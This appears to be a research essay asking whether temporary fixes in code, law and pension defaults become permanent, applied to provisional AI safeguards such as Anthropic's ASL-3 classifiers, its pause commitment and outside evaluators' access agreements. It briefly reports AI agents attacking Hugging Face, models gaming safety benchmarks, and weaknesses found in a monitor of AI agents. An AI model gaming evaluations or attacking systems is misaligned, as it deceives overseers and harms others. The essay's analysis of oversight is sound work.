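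The software that identified the notes was also often wrong. The researchers checked 377 of the comments it had picked out in language-model projects, and in 166 of them the programmer had not admitted to any shortcut. The survival figures therefore mix real stopgaps with ordinary comments, which programmers may delete for different reasons.

Selvanayagam and colleagues also compared the quarter of notes that lasted longest with the quarter that disappeared soonest. In language-model projects, file size was among the best predictors of a long-lasting note. Notes that arrived in batches of changes with more than 500 lines or ten files tended to last three to four times as long. This fits the idea that a shortcut becomes harder to remove as more code depends on it. Large files may also be harder to understand.

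### Notes that people track

Programmers seem to remove a shortcut more often when they have recorded it somewhere visible. *When and Why Your Code Starts to Smell Bad* examined 200 open-source projects for signs of poor design, which programmers had not necessarily acknowledged, and found that about 80 percent of these flaws remained. *Identification and Remediation of Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Issue Trackers* (2020) looked at Hadoop and Camel, where programmers resolved an average of 71.7 percent of the shortcuts they had logged in a shared list of tasks, but removed only about half of the notes about shortcuts in the code.

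A shared list may help because other people can see the task and ask about it. But programmers probably log the problems they already intend to fix, so some of the difference would exist without the list. A fair test would be to log a random half of a project's shortcuts and leave the rest as notes.

Some notes have exit conditions. One that Selvanayagam and colleagues found reads "TODO: Remove once accelerate is updated", where accelerate is a software library maintained by someone else. *Wait For It* (2019) calls such notes "on-hold" and looks for them in a random sample of 335 removals from Maldonado's data. Anyone can check whether the library has been updated, but a bare "TODO" doesn't say when to act. Comparing how long notes with and without exit conditions survive would be an easy way to test whether the conditions work.

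The task lists also show that averages can mislead. Half of the repairs took no more than 25 hours, but the mean was 872 hours, or about 36 days, because a minority took very long. A mixture of easy and hard cases can make stopgaps look as if they become entrenched with age. Suppose a project has 80 easy stopgaps, each with an 80 percent chance of removal every year, and 20 hard ones, each with a 5 percent chance:

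| Year | Stopgaps at the start | Removed during the year | Removal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 65 | 65% |
| 2 | 35 | 14 | 39% |
| 3 | 21 | 3 | 16% |
| 4 | 18 | 1 | 8% |

The removal rate falls from 65 to 8 percent even though no stopgap has become harder to remove. By the fourth year, nearly all the remaining stopgaps are ones that were hard to remove from the start. A low removal rate among old stopgaps is therefore poor evidence for increasing returns or any other process that strengthens with time.

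Overall, the studies of code are evidence against the claim that stopgaps usually last. Programmers remove about half of the shortcuts they admit to, typically within a couple of years, without deadlines or outside pressure. They replace a smaller share with something better, but even by that measure, "nothing is so permanent as a temporary fix" is an exaggeration.

### Laws that expire

A law with an expiry date ends unless somebody renews it, whereas a shortcut in code stays until somebody removes it. In *Temporary Legislation*, Gersen (2007) argues that this automatic expiry is the only formal difference between temporary and permanent laws, but that it is important because blocking a repeal is almost certainly easier than passing a new law. Supporters strong enough to protect a permanent law may therefore be too weak to renew a temporary one.

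Temporary laws are also much more common than people tend to assume. By the mid-1770s, most colonial legislatures in America had standing committees to report on which temporary laws needed renewal. Gersen describes most of the legislation that the US Congress passes as temporary. His examples ended in very different ways:

| Law | Original term | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| England's first bankruptcy discharge, 1705 | 3 years | Parliament continued it several times, until 1732 |
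| US Bankruptcy Act, 1800 | 5 years | Congress repealed it two years early |
| Independent counsels to investigate officials, 1978 | 5 years | Congress renewed it several times, then let it lapse |
| US ban on certain assault weapons, 1994 | 10 years | It lapsed, despite proposals to make it permanent |
| US terrorism insurance, 2002 | 3 years | Congress renewed it in 2005, 2007, 2015 and 2019 |

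The terrorism insurance programme is a temporary measure that has outlasted the reason for it. After the attacks of September 2001, the companies that insure insurers stopped covering terrorism, so ordinary insurers wanted to drop it too. Under the programme, the government shares the largest losses. Congress took more than a year to pass it, and Gersen notes that the market had already recovered significantly by then, but Congress has kept the programme going.

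These examples can't give a renewal rate, because Gersen chose them to show how varied temporary laws are. The closest thing to a systematic trial was in the late 1970s, when about half of the US states passed laws that would close agencies or cancel regulations unless legislators reviewed and renewed them. The reviews took a lot of work, and the idea soon lost support. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi guessed that the reviews had abolished only trivial regulations, which the states would have repealed anyway.

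An expiry date might improve decisions even if it rarely ends anything. Alexander Hamilton defended the constitutional rule that Congress may fund an army for no more than two years at a time, arguing that it would force a regular public debate. The United States has kept an army ever since, but Congress has had to vote for it. Gersen thinks that expiry dates let lawmakers use what they have learned, especially about new risks, but Kysar (2011) argues that they do not tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. This disagreement matters less if renewal takes no thought, as often seems to be the case with national emergencies.

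### Renewal by notice and renewal by vote

When a US president declares a national emergency, the government gains special powers. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026) explains that, under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the emergency ends after one year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it. Renewal requires only that notice, with no vote or evidence.

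Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists all 91 emergencies up to June 2026. Sorting them by their latest status gives this count:

| Status in June 2026 | Emergencies |
|---|---|
| Renewed by a president and still running | 44 |
| Ended by a president | 32 |
| Ended by Congress | 1 |
| Expired, or never renewed | 5 |
| Too recent to need renewal, or unclear | 9 |

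The list includes emergencies that hardly anyone remembers, so it largely avoids the bias of counting only well-known cases that lasted. Recent emergencies have had little time to end, so a fairer measure leaves them out. Presidents declared 56 of the 91 emergencies by mid-2016, and 24 of those, or 43 percent, were still in effect in mid-2026. The oldest, which blocks Iranian government property, dates from November 1979.

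Ending an emergency also changed little in some cases. In at least four, the order that ended an emergency declared a new one on much the same subject. An emergency about Russian uranium expired in 2013, but the president had declared a replacement a year earlier. The expiry rule can also fail, apparently without anyone noticing. One of the Iran emergencies technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal notice was late, and the government then continued it as before.

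Originally, a majority in both houses of Congress could end an emergency without the president's signature, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that such votes were unconstitutional (Diamond 2026, *One Emergency After Another*). Congress now needs two-thirds of each house to end an emergency if the president objects. The one-year limit stayed the same while the check behind it weakened, which is another example of drift. In January 2026, President Trump extended an emergency about energy supply for a year without further explanation.

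These figures probably overstate how often measures meant to be temporary persist. Many of the long-running emergencies exist to support economic sanctions, and Diamond describes the law behind them as a standard tool of foreign policy. A president who renews one may intend a permanent policy and be using the legal form available. By contrast, the emergency that President Bush declared in September 2005, after Hurricane Katrina, ended within two months.

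Congress passed the Patriot Act six weeks after the attacks of September 2001, with 16 of its provisions due to expire at the end of 2005. After an intense debate and a short extension, Congress made 14 of them permanent in March 2006 and gave the other two a new expiry date. Those two let investigators obtain business records and follow a suspect who keeps changing phones. Congress then voted several more times to keep them, along with a third power from a 2004 law.

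All three lapsed on 15 March 2020, by which time the two original provisions had lasted more than 18 years instead of the planned four. The House had passed a renewal a few days earlier, but the Senate did not pass a different version until May. House leaders then dropped the final vote after President Trump threatened a veto. Investigators could still use the powers in cases that had begun before the deadline.

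Requiring a vote therefore did not make removal quick, and it gave lawmakers an occasion to make most of the powers permanent. But it also gave opponents repeated chances to block renewal. A measure with a 95 percent chance of renewal each time has a 60 percent chance of surviving ten renewals. If the chance each time is 80 percent, the chance of surviving all ten falls to 11 percent. An expiry date is therefore most effective when the people who want to keep the arrangement need someone else's agreement.

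### Experiments on defaults

Studies of code and law cannot isolate a default's influence on people, because old arrangements also differ from new ones in cost and quality. Pension studies can isolate it better, because an employee can usually change the default with a phone call or a form.

In 2001, the economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea published a study of a large American company that had changed its pension plan in April 1998. Employees hired before that date had to sign up to save. The company enrolled new employees automatically, put 3 percent of their pay into a low-risk fund, and let them leave or change the terms. Participation was 86 percent among the automatically enrolled employees, compared with 49 percent among those hired in the year before the change. Many of the new employees also kept the 3 percent rate and the low-risk fund, a combination that few earlier employees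 had chosen.

The company did not assign people at random, so other differences between the two groups may have contributed. But those differences would not easily explain a gap of 37 percentage points, and the popularity of a combination that few people otherwise chose is direct evidence of the default's effect.

In 2019, Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 studies of defaults, with 73,675 participants in total. On average, making an option the default raised the choice of it by 0.68 standard deviations, which is roughly equivalent to an increase from 50 to 75 percent of people choosing it. The results varied widely, with several studies finding no clear effect and two finding that people chose an option less often when it was the default. Defaults had a stronger effect when people saw them as a recommendation or as the status quo, and a stopgap that everybody already uses may well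 seem like both.

The average of 0.68 may be too high, since journals are more likely to publish striking results. In 2022, Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed a larger collection of experiments on nudges, which are changes in how a choice is presented that leave people free to choose. After correcting for unpublished results, they estimated an average effect of 0.04 standard deviations. That collection included many weaker methods, such as reminders, so the figure does not apply to defaults specifically, but it is still a reason to treat 0.68 as an upper estimate.

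The effects of defaults can also shrink with time, because it is much easier to get people to accept a default on the first day than to keep them in it for decades. In 2024, James Choi and colleagues examined nine company pension plans, accounting for people changing jobs and withdrawing their savings. They found that automatic enrolment raised saving by only about 0.6 percent of income in the long run.

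Temporary rules might even help people move away from a default. In *Libertarian Paternalism, Path Dependence, and Temporary Law*, Ginsburg, Masur and McAdams (2013) propose temporary law as a different kind of nudge. For example, a city could close a street to cars for a year and then let the rule lapse. If residents had objected only because they were used to the traffic, they might vote to keep the street closed. An operator could similarly switch off a central component for a day, with notice, to let users find out whether they still needed it.

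### Overlooking removal

People may also keep a temporary component because removing it does not occur to them. Gabrielle Adams and colleagues tested this in eight experiments published in 2021. In one, 197 people had to strengthen a Lego structure whose roof rested on a single block at one corner. They would earn a dollar if the roof could hold a heavy brick, minus ten cents for each block they added.

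The best solution was to remove the corner block, which cost nothing and let the roof rest on the solid layer below. Of the people who received only the basic instructions, 41 percent removed the block, compared with 61 percent of those who were also told that removing pieces was free.

The reminder contained no information about whether removal was a good idea, so it should have made little difference to people who had already considered removal and preferred to add blocks. Its effect therefore suggests that many people had not thought of removal. Adams and colleagues found the same tendency outside the laboratory. When a new university president asked for suggestions, only 11 percent of the ideas involved getting rid of something.

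This tendency could explain some cases in which a leftover component did harm. At Ronin, nobody revoked a permission after it had served its purpose, and there is no sign that anyone argued for keeping it. A reminder to look for unused permissions might have been enough. The tendency explains much less about Bitcoin's alert key, because developers proposed removing the key several times and disagreed about whether that was wise. It also doesn't explain why relays survive on Ethereum, where researchers have been trying for years to make them unnecessary.

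### How far the findings reach

None of these samples consists of shared infrastructure, and the differences affect what each one can predict. The differences in what happens if nobody acts and in who must agree to removal are especially important.

| Arrangement | If nobody acts | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary fix in code | It stays | Usually one programmer |
| Law that needs a vote to renew | It ends | Anyone with enough votes to block renewal |
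| National emergency | It ends | The president, or two-thirds of Congress |
| Pension default | It stays | Each employee, for themselves |
| Bluesky's identity directory | It stays | Bluesky, although users need a successor |
| Network address translation | It stays | Each network separately |

Programmers can often delete a temporary fix without asking anyone, so the removal rates for code probably overstate how often temporary infrastructure is removed. Suppose one programmer has a 90 percent chance of removing a shortcut within a few years. If a shared component disappears only when ten organizations have stopped using it, and each independently has a 90 percent chance of stopping in that time, the component has about a 35 percent chance of disappearing. In practice the organizations influence one another, which could raise or lower this figure. The studies of code are most relevant to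 components that one team controls and few outsiders rely on.

Laws are a better guide to exit conditions, because lawmakers have used such conditions for centuries and the results are public. But a surveillance power can lapse overnight with no need for a substitute. If a network's only directory expired, its users would lose contact with one another, so the pressure to extend the deadline would be much stronger. Ethereum's developers postponed their difficulty bomb six times for this reason. An operator that can extend its own deadline is much like a president who can renew an emergency, and 24 emergencies have lasted at least a decade, which suggests that such a deadline is a weak constraint.

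The experiments on defaults concern individuals who can switch alone and benefit at once. Users of a network gain little from switching unless others do too, so they have an additional reason to stay. On the other hand, professional engineers choose many infrastructure settings, and they may be more careful than new employees filling in pension forms. Engineers still sometimes neglect settings, as ISC found when servers kept consulting its lookaside registry long after it was empty.

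Researchers could directly estimate how often stopgaps in shared infrastructure become permanent. The IETF's numbered memos are public and go back decades, so researchers could search them for words such as "interim" and "short-term", draw a random sample from before 2010, and record what became of each proposal. They would have to separate the many stopgaps that nobody adopted from those that people used and then removed.

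## What the cases predict for AI safeguards

A provisional safety measure is an AI safeguard or oversight arrangement that its makers describe as interim, precautionary or tied to a passing phase. The infrastructure stopgaps that became permanent are weak evidence that provisional safety measures will too. Stopgaps don't reliably last, since programmers remove about half of the shortcuts they admit to. Where infrastructure stopgaps did last, the reasons often don't apply to safeguards.

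Many of the stopgaps that lasted were cheap to keep, like Bluesky's directory, or profitable, like some rollups' sequencers. A safeguard often slows its operator down or loses it money or customers. Suppose an AI company promises that outsiders will test each new model for two weeks before release "until better methods exist". The company loses two weeks on every model, even if the testers find nothing, while its rivals may lose none.

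A directory usually keeps running if its operator neglects it, but the tests stop unless somebody arranges them for each new model. Some safeguards, such as a filter that stays on until engineers switch it off, are more like the directory. But a safeguard that people must keep repeating is more likely to lapse without being replaced than to become permanent.

### Erosion under cost pressure

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) explains how organizations become less safe without anyone deciding that they should. Workers look for easier ways to do their jobs, and managers press them to cut costs. These pressures gradually move everyday practice toward the point where accidents happen.

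Backup safeguards make this movement hard to notice, because people can neglect one of them without any visible effect. Suppose a company has four independent safeguards, each of which stops 90 percent of the dangerous failures that reach it, and 20 such failures occur every year:

| Safeguards still working | Failures that get through | Average time between accidents |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 500 years |
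| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 50 years |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 5 years |
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 6 months |

With only two safeguards left, the company would still have an 82 percent chance of getting through a year without an accident. Its managers could easily conclude that the other two had been unnecessary.

Rasmussen's main example was the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge, though he also cited Bhopal and Chernobyl. People in different parts of the ferry company had each tried to save money, and none could see how their decisions combined. Investigations of disasters can't reveal how many organizations faced the same pressure and stayed safe, so they don't show how common this erosion is. *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces the process in a computer simulation, which is evidence that his account is coherent but not that the process is typical.

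Rasmussen thought safety campaigns could counteract cost pressure, but only while they continued. He considered showing people exactly where the danger begins more promising. This is difficult with AI because, as Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control.

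### The crisis ratchet

In his 1987 book *Crisis and Leviathan*, the economic historian Robert Higgs described a pressure in the opposite direction, arguing that the US federal government grew mainly because of the two world wars and the Great Depression. According to Econlib, the government gave up much of the added power after each crisis, but never all of it. Higgs called this a ratchet effect. If a government gains ten powers in each crisis and later gives up seven, three crises leave it with nine extra powers.

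The F. A. Hayek Program lists new agencies, bigger budgets and changed attitudes among the things that outlast an emergency. A review of the book, *Delineating the Dead Hand of the Past*, notes that people accept price controls more easily if they have lived under them before.

By conventional measures, the US government was three to six times as large in the 1980s as in 1900, according to the Independent Institute. That growth fits Higgs's account, but governments also grow for other reasons, such as demand for pensions and health care. Higgs thought that a crisis was not enough on its own and that ideology also mattered. Fewer than half of the older US national emergencies are still in effect, which suggests that the ratchet is real but far from universal.

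Rasmussen wrote about burdens that people want to shed, and Higgs about powers that their holders want to keep. Both can be right about the same arrangement. If a government opens an office after an accident to inspect AI models, the office could keep its staff and budget for decades while its inspections become shorter and less thorough.

Persistence can also create new dangers. In *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, Peterson (2026) models a government that uses AI to make administrative decisions more cheaply. To keep those decisions lawful, officials write fixed criteria and record how each decision meets them. This makes blatant abuse easier to catch, but a later government with worse intentions can study the criteria and revise its decisions until they pass. The governments in between may find the system hard to dismantle, even if the pressure to save money was temporary. The model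 does not show how often this happens, but the possibility is a reason to ask who might inherit a safeguard.

### Prediction 1: safeguards that benefit their operator last

A safeguard will probably persist if it brings its operator revenue or control, and weaken if it only burdens the operator. For example, an identity check that also gives a company useful data about its customers is more likely to last than a test that only delays a product.

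To test this, researchers could list provisional measures as companies and governments announce them, and immediately ask people to judge whether each one benefits its operator. Later judgments would be less reliable, because somebody who already knows that a safeguard survived can nearly always find a benefit, such as good publicity. Two years later, the researchers would measure how many testing hours and staff each safeguard still had, and how many models it still covered. The prediction would be wrong if the safeguards judged to have no benefit for their operators had shrunk no more than the others. Researchers should also record whether a court, regulator or large customer could punish the operator for weakening a safeguard, since that could keep it in place even if it doesn't benefit the operator.

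### Prediction 2: copied numbers survive

A provisional number or definition will probably last if others copy it. Suppose a company says that, for now, it will run extra tests on any model that costs more than $100 million to train. Rivals adopt the figure, a legislature puts it in a law, and insurers write it into contracts. Training then becomes cheaper, and the company lowers its own figure to $20 million, but the figure in the law and the contracts is still $100 million.

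Copying a standard does not always make it hard to change. Rollup teams adopted L2BEAT's tests, yet L2BEAT kept revising them. A number is probably hardest to change when people copy the figure itself without agreeing to follow later revisions.

A test would compare figures that others copied within a year with figures that nobody copied, and check which were still in use five years later. Good figures attract more copies and need less revision, so the most informative cases would be figures that their own authors later called wrong.

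### Prediction 3: removal on schedule takes preparation

A temporary arrangement will probably end on schedule only if it has an end date, a working successor and someone paid to complete its removal. The earlier removals are clearer evidence for needing a working successor than for needing an early date or a dedicated budget.

The prediction applies only to replacing a safeguard, so a test must distinguish replacement from letting a safeguard lapse, which takes no preparation. Researchers could record which of the three conditions each arrangement met when its operator set the end date, then check whether the successor was doing the safeguard's job within six months of the end date. The prediction would fail if arrangements with only an end date had a working successor by then as often as those that met all three conditions.

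### Prediction 4: the description changes first

Judging by these cases, an operator will probably stop calling an arrangement provisional before it becomes permanent. Bluesky stopped calling its directory a "placeholder" while the directory was still in place, and supporters of Ethereum's relay replacement began to emphasize other benefits before relays had lost any business.

National emergencies are an exception. The one declared over Iranian property in 1979 is still called an emergency because the president's powers depend on that label. The prediction therefore applies mainly where the word "temporary" has become embarrassing or puts off customers.

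Researchers could use archived web pages to test whether dropping the word "temporary" predicts that an arrangement will become permanent, but they would have to include arrangements that did not last. Suppose that 30 of 100 provisional arrangements become permanent, and that operators drop the word beforehand in 18 of those 30 and in 14 of the other 70. Then 56 percent of the arrangements that lose the word become permanent, compared with 18 percent of those that keep it. If the two percentages were about equal, the change of wording would be useless as a warning.

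### Where the comparison is weak

AI capabilities change much faster than internet protocols. An address translator from the 1990s would still work on many networks, but a safeguard designed for one AI model may be useless for the next, even if the company follows it exactly. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives an example. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished version of a model, shortly before its release. Such tests could not have caught the problem behind a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Cotra adds that it is hard to tell whether a model that does well on a safety benchmark has merely learned in training to game it.

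Anyone checking the four predictions should therefore ask whether a safeguard still exists and whether it still works. One way to test whether it works is to attack it. In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that two researchers had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents and had found several new weaknesses.

Few AI safeguards depend on compatibility between users, either. A browser and a website must use the same protocol, but a company can replace its test for dangerous capabilities without asking anyone else to change theirs. Increasing returns should therefore entrench safeguards less than they entrench protocols, which makes safeguards easier to replace or abandon, whether they are good or bad. Trust lists such as C2PA's are an exception, because camera and validator makers need to rely on the same list.

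Some safeguards may also deserve to last, just as a rollup's council can be worth keeping while the code is unreliable. A company that requires people to approve an AI agent's riskier actions "for now" might be right to require it for decades. The greater danger may be that approval becomes a formality. A reviewer who has to review 400 actions in an eight-hour day can spend 72 seconds on each. If the agent's work grows tenfold and the company hires no more reviewers, that falls to about seven seconds.

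### An evaluator's access agreement

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations, which critics considered much narrower than his promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). One is with Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that will examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation by its models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms:

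- Transluce's staff get six weeks of access from early December to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides.
- OpenAI must approve each member of the team.
- Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the cost of computing.
- OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results about internal models. Transluce can disclose which requests for access OpenAI refused and whether restrictions affected its conclusions.

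The agreement uses OpenAI's time and computing power, and it could lead to embarrassing findings. But OpenAI controls who gets access, what they see and some of what they publish. If operators keep what benefits them, these controls should survive in later agreements, while access should widen slowly or shrink.

Recent events at a rival, Anthropic, are evidence against a simple version of this prediction. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that six METR staff can publish their findings without a veto under a newer arrangement. Public alarm and competition can apparently strengthen a burdensome safeguard, much like Rasmussen's safety campaigns,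 but the alarm and competition may not last. Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Anthropic also kept some control over publication, and it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

OpenAI told NPR that there are currently no standards for such assessments, so other companies may copy its terms. One rule to watch is in its agreement with another evaluator, Apollo Research. If employees whom OpenAI has not pre-approved contact Apollo's staff, the staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. If several companies adopt this rule in 2027, it should still be common in 2030, even if evaluators dislike it. OpenAI could easily drop the rule if no other company adopts it.

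The Transluce pilot should end on time, in about mid-January 2027, because the access stops unless OpenAI extends it. The follow-up is much less certain. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, but they have not settled the details. Transluce will also need money from elsewhere if it continues to refuse payment from OpenAI. Donors do support this kind of work, since METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, but that money is METR's. The follow-up has no firm start date, finished terms or announced budget, so it will probably start late or cover less than planned. This forecast will be wrong if Transluce begins work with clearly broader access by the end of March 2027. The main risk is a gap in oversight, which is the opposite of what the simple inference predicts.

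OpenAI may already be changing how it describes the programme. Altman promised employee-like access, but Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, noticed that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord, a pledge by AI companies to work with outside auditors or evaluators, and did not mention Altman's stronger promise. He hoped the pilot would lead to something better. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* still uses the words "pilot" and "first phase", which suggest that more will follow. If OpenAI drops those words while the access is still narrow, the narrow version will probably last, but if it widens the access first, dropping them would mean only that the trial was over.

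## Provisional safety measures at AI companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have described several of their safeguards as precautionary, experimental or temporary. Five of these safeguards allow a first check of the four predictions. They are well documented but not a random sample, and the oldest dates only from May 2025.

| Measure | Why it counts as provisional | Exit condition | Outcome by December 2026 |
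|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ASL-3 protections, May 2025 | "Precautionary and provisional" | A finding that the model is not dangerous enough to need them | Redescribed as permanent |
| OpenAI's "High" biology classification, July 2025 | A precaution taken without definitive evidence | None known | Kept unchanged, as far as is known |
| Anthropic's limited release of Mythos, April 2026 | Access limited until better safeguards existed | Safeguards that reliably prevent misuse | Removed for a safeguarded version, kept for the less restricted one |
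| Claude's priority on human oversight, January 2026 | Tied to the current phase of AI development | None | Kept unchanged |
| Outside evaluators inside both companies, late 2026 | A "pilot" at OpenAI, an "experiment" at Anthropic | Fixed for one pilot, otherwise none known | Too recent to classify |

Anthropic's largest retreat was on something else, a commitment to pause that many people had taken to be firm.

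### Anthropic's ASL-3 protections

The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks. It paired dangerous capabilities with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). By 2025, ASL-3 applied to models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, make or use weapons of mass destruction.

In May 2025 Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections to a new model, Claude Opus 4, without having established that the model was capable enough to require them. Opus 4 had done clearly better than its predecessor on the relevant tests, so the company could no longer rule out the danger. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls the step a "precautionary measure", and another announcement, quoted in Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, used the words "precautionary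 and provisional action". Anthropic was still studying whether Opus 4 needed the protections and might return to the lighter ASL-2 if it did not.

ASL-3 required Anthropic to make it hard for most attackers to steal the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. It also had to make the model robust against persistent attempts at misuse. The main defence against misuse is a classifier, a separate AI model that screens conversations:

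1. Anthropic sorts possible uses into prohibited ones, permissible ones that touch on weapons, and clearly harmless ones.
2. It generates artificial requests and answers of each kind.
3. It trains the classifier on these examples to block the prohibited uses and allow the rest.
4. The classifier then checks what users type and what Claude writes, and stops an answer that crosses the line.

Anthropic also pays outsiders to find universal jailbreaks, ways of wording requests that reliably get past the defences.

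Anthropic never settled whether Opus 4 needed these measures. In its February 2026 Risk Report, nine months later, the company still had "high uncertainty" about whether its ASL-3 models crossed the threshold. In one trial, participants had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 percent, and those who also had Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63 percent, give or take 13 points. Anthropic's threshold was 2.8 times the first group's score, or 70 percent, which was above the Opus 4 group's score but within its margin of error. On two virology tests, newer models scored about 0.9, above the threshold of 0.8.

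Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but it too was inconclusive. Anthropic (2026) explained that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. By February the company was applying ASL-3 to every model about as capable as Opus 4 or more capable. It saved the expensive trials for weaker models that might not need the protections. A late finding that Opus 4 was harmless would therefore have changed little. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its next generation of models treated them as capable of helping with known chemical and biological weapons.

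In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve on" the ASL-3 protections, so a measure it might have switched off within months is now a standing commitment. The protections probably lasted partly because they were affordable. Anthropic reported reasonable costs and expected only a moderate increase in computing. It probably also helped that Anthropic kept them on while the danger was uncertain. If it had required proof of danger first, the same uncertainty would have prevented it from introducing them.

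Not every part lasted. Anthropic had planned to review conversations afterward with slower, more accurate classifiers, but by February it had made this a low priority because the results were not "actionable enough". It had also exempted some users from the real-time classifiers, including up to 10,000 at one life sciences company.

A much larger, accidental gap left the classifiers off for eleven months on the platforms where contractors test and rate Claude's answers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). About 50,000 people had access. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so no reviewer would have seen a warning. A model Anthropic later used to search the transcripts flagged 1,197 as high-risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate testing, and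 staff who read those 62 found no clearly concerning misuse.

As with Ronin's leftover permission, the exception survived because nobody was looking for it. Anthropic rated the risk from its models as "very low" in February, while the gap was still open, and corrected that rating to "low" in August. Anyone who checked only the written policy would have concluded that the safeguard was fully in force.

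OpenAI took a similar precaution in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer. It treated the system as having "High" capability in biology and applied the corresponding safeguards, though it acknowledged having no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It did the same for GPT-5 a month later and for other models that year, so the precaution soon covered a whole line of models, as it had at Anthropic. OpenAI is not known to have since established whether ChatGPT agent could provide such help.

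### The commitment to pause

In a passage quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic's original policy implied that the company would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force when ASL-3 began, still publicly committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

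Version 3.0, published in February 2026, makes any required delay depend on Anthropic's rivals. Suppose the company has built a model that could greatly speed up AI research, and needs six months to make it safe:

| Situation | Before February 2026 | Since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No rival is close | Pause until the safeguards are adequate | Delay, for as long as Anthropic has a significant lead |
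| All close rivals have strong safeguards | Pause until the safeguards are adequate | Delay until Anthropic at least matches them |
| A close rival has weak safeguards | Pause until the safeguards are adequate | No commitment to delay |

A pause would hurt Anthropic most in the third situation, because the rival could take its customers. Anthropic's main argument is that a pause would also do the least good there. If careful companies stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones determine how fast AI develops, and the careful ones can no longer do safety research on the best models.

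Anthropic gave other reasons too. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but the test results were too ambiguous, and the US government had come to favour competitiveness over safety rules. Some of the later safeguards may also be impossible for one company to build. The research organization RAND considers security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept its promise by making the higher levels easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose. In a statement to Business Insider reported by Firstpost, it also cited "heightened competition".

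Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word, and he asks why any other company should make such a commitment if Anthropic cannot. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that they prefer a company that is honest about its constraints to one that makes promises it cannot keep, but they worry that others will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

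Anthropic had always called the policy a living document, and earlier versions warned that it might lower its requirements if a rival went ahead without similar safeguards. But the company acknowledged in February that this situation "has not yet arisen". It gave up the commitment before anyone had tested it, so the episode shows only that the commitment was hard to keep in the policy, and it is unknown whether Anthropic would have paused.

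The contrast with ASL-3 fits the prediction that safeguards weaken when they only burden their operator. Anthropic kept the manageable safeguard, which it had called provisional, and dropped the potentially ruinous one, which had sounded firm, so its labels were a poor guide here to what it would keep.

### Revisions to the policy

Anthropic published four versions of the policy in its first 20 months and five more between February and July 2026. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) shows changes in both directions:

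| Version | Date | Selected changes | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Adds a weapons threshold, but drops a promise to define each level's tests before reaching the level below | Mixed |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Excludes all sophisticated insiders from the thieves that ASL-3 must stop | Looser |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Ties delays to rivals' behaviour, but requires regular Risk Reports | Mixed |
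| 3.1 | April 2026 | States that Anthropic may pause even when the policy does not require it | Clarification |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Lets Anthropic's outside trustees request external review | Stricter |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Narrows the threshold for novel weapons | Looser |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Requires Anthropic to disclose when it redacts a report, but lets fewer staff read the full text | Mixed |

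Version 2.2 took effect in the same month as ASL-3. Anthropic's reason was that a universal jailbreak would put a dangerous model in many more hands than theft by an employee would. This is reasonable, but it would have been more convincing if Anthropic had said it long before it had to meet the standard.

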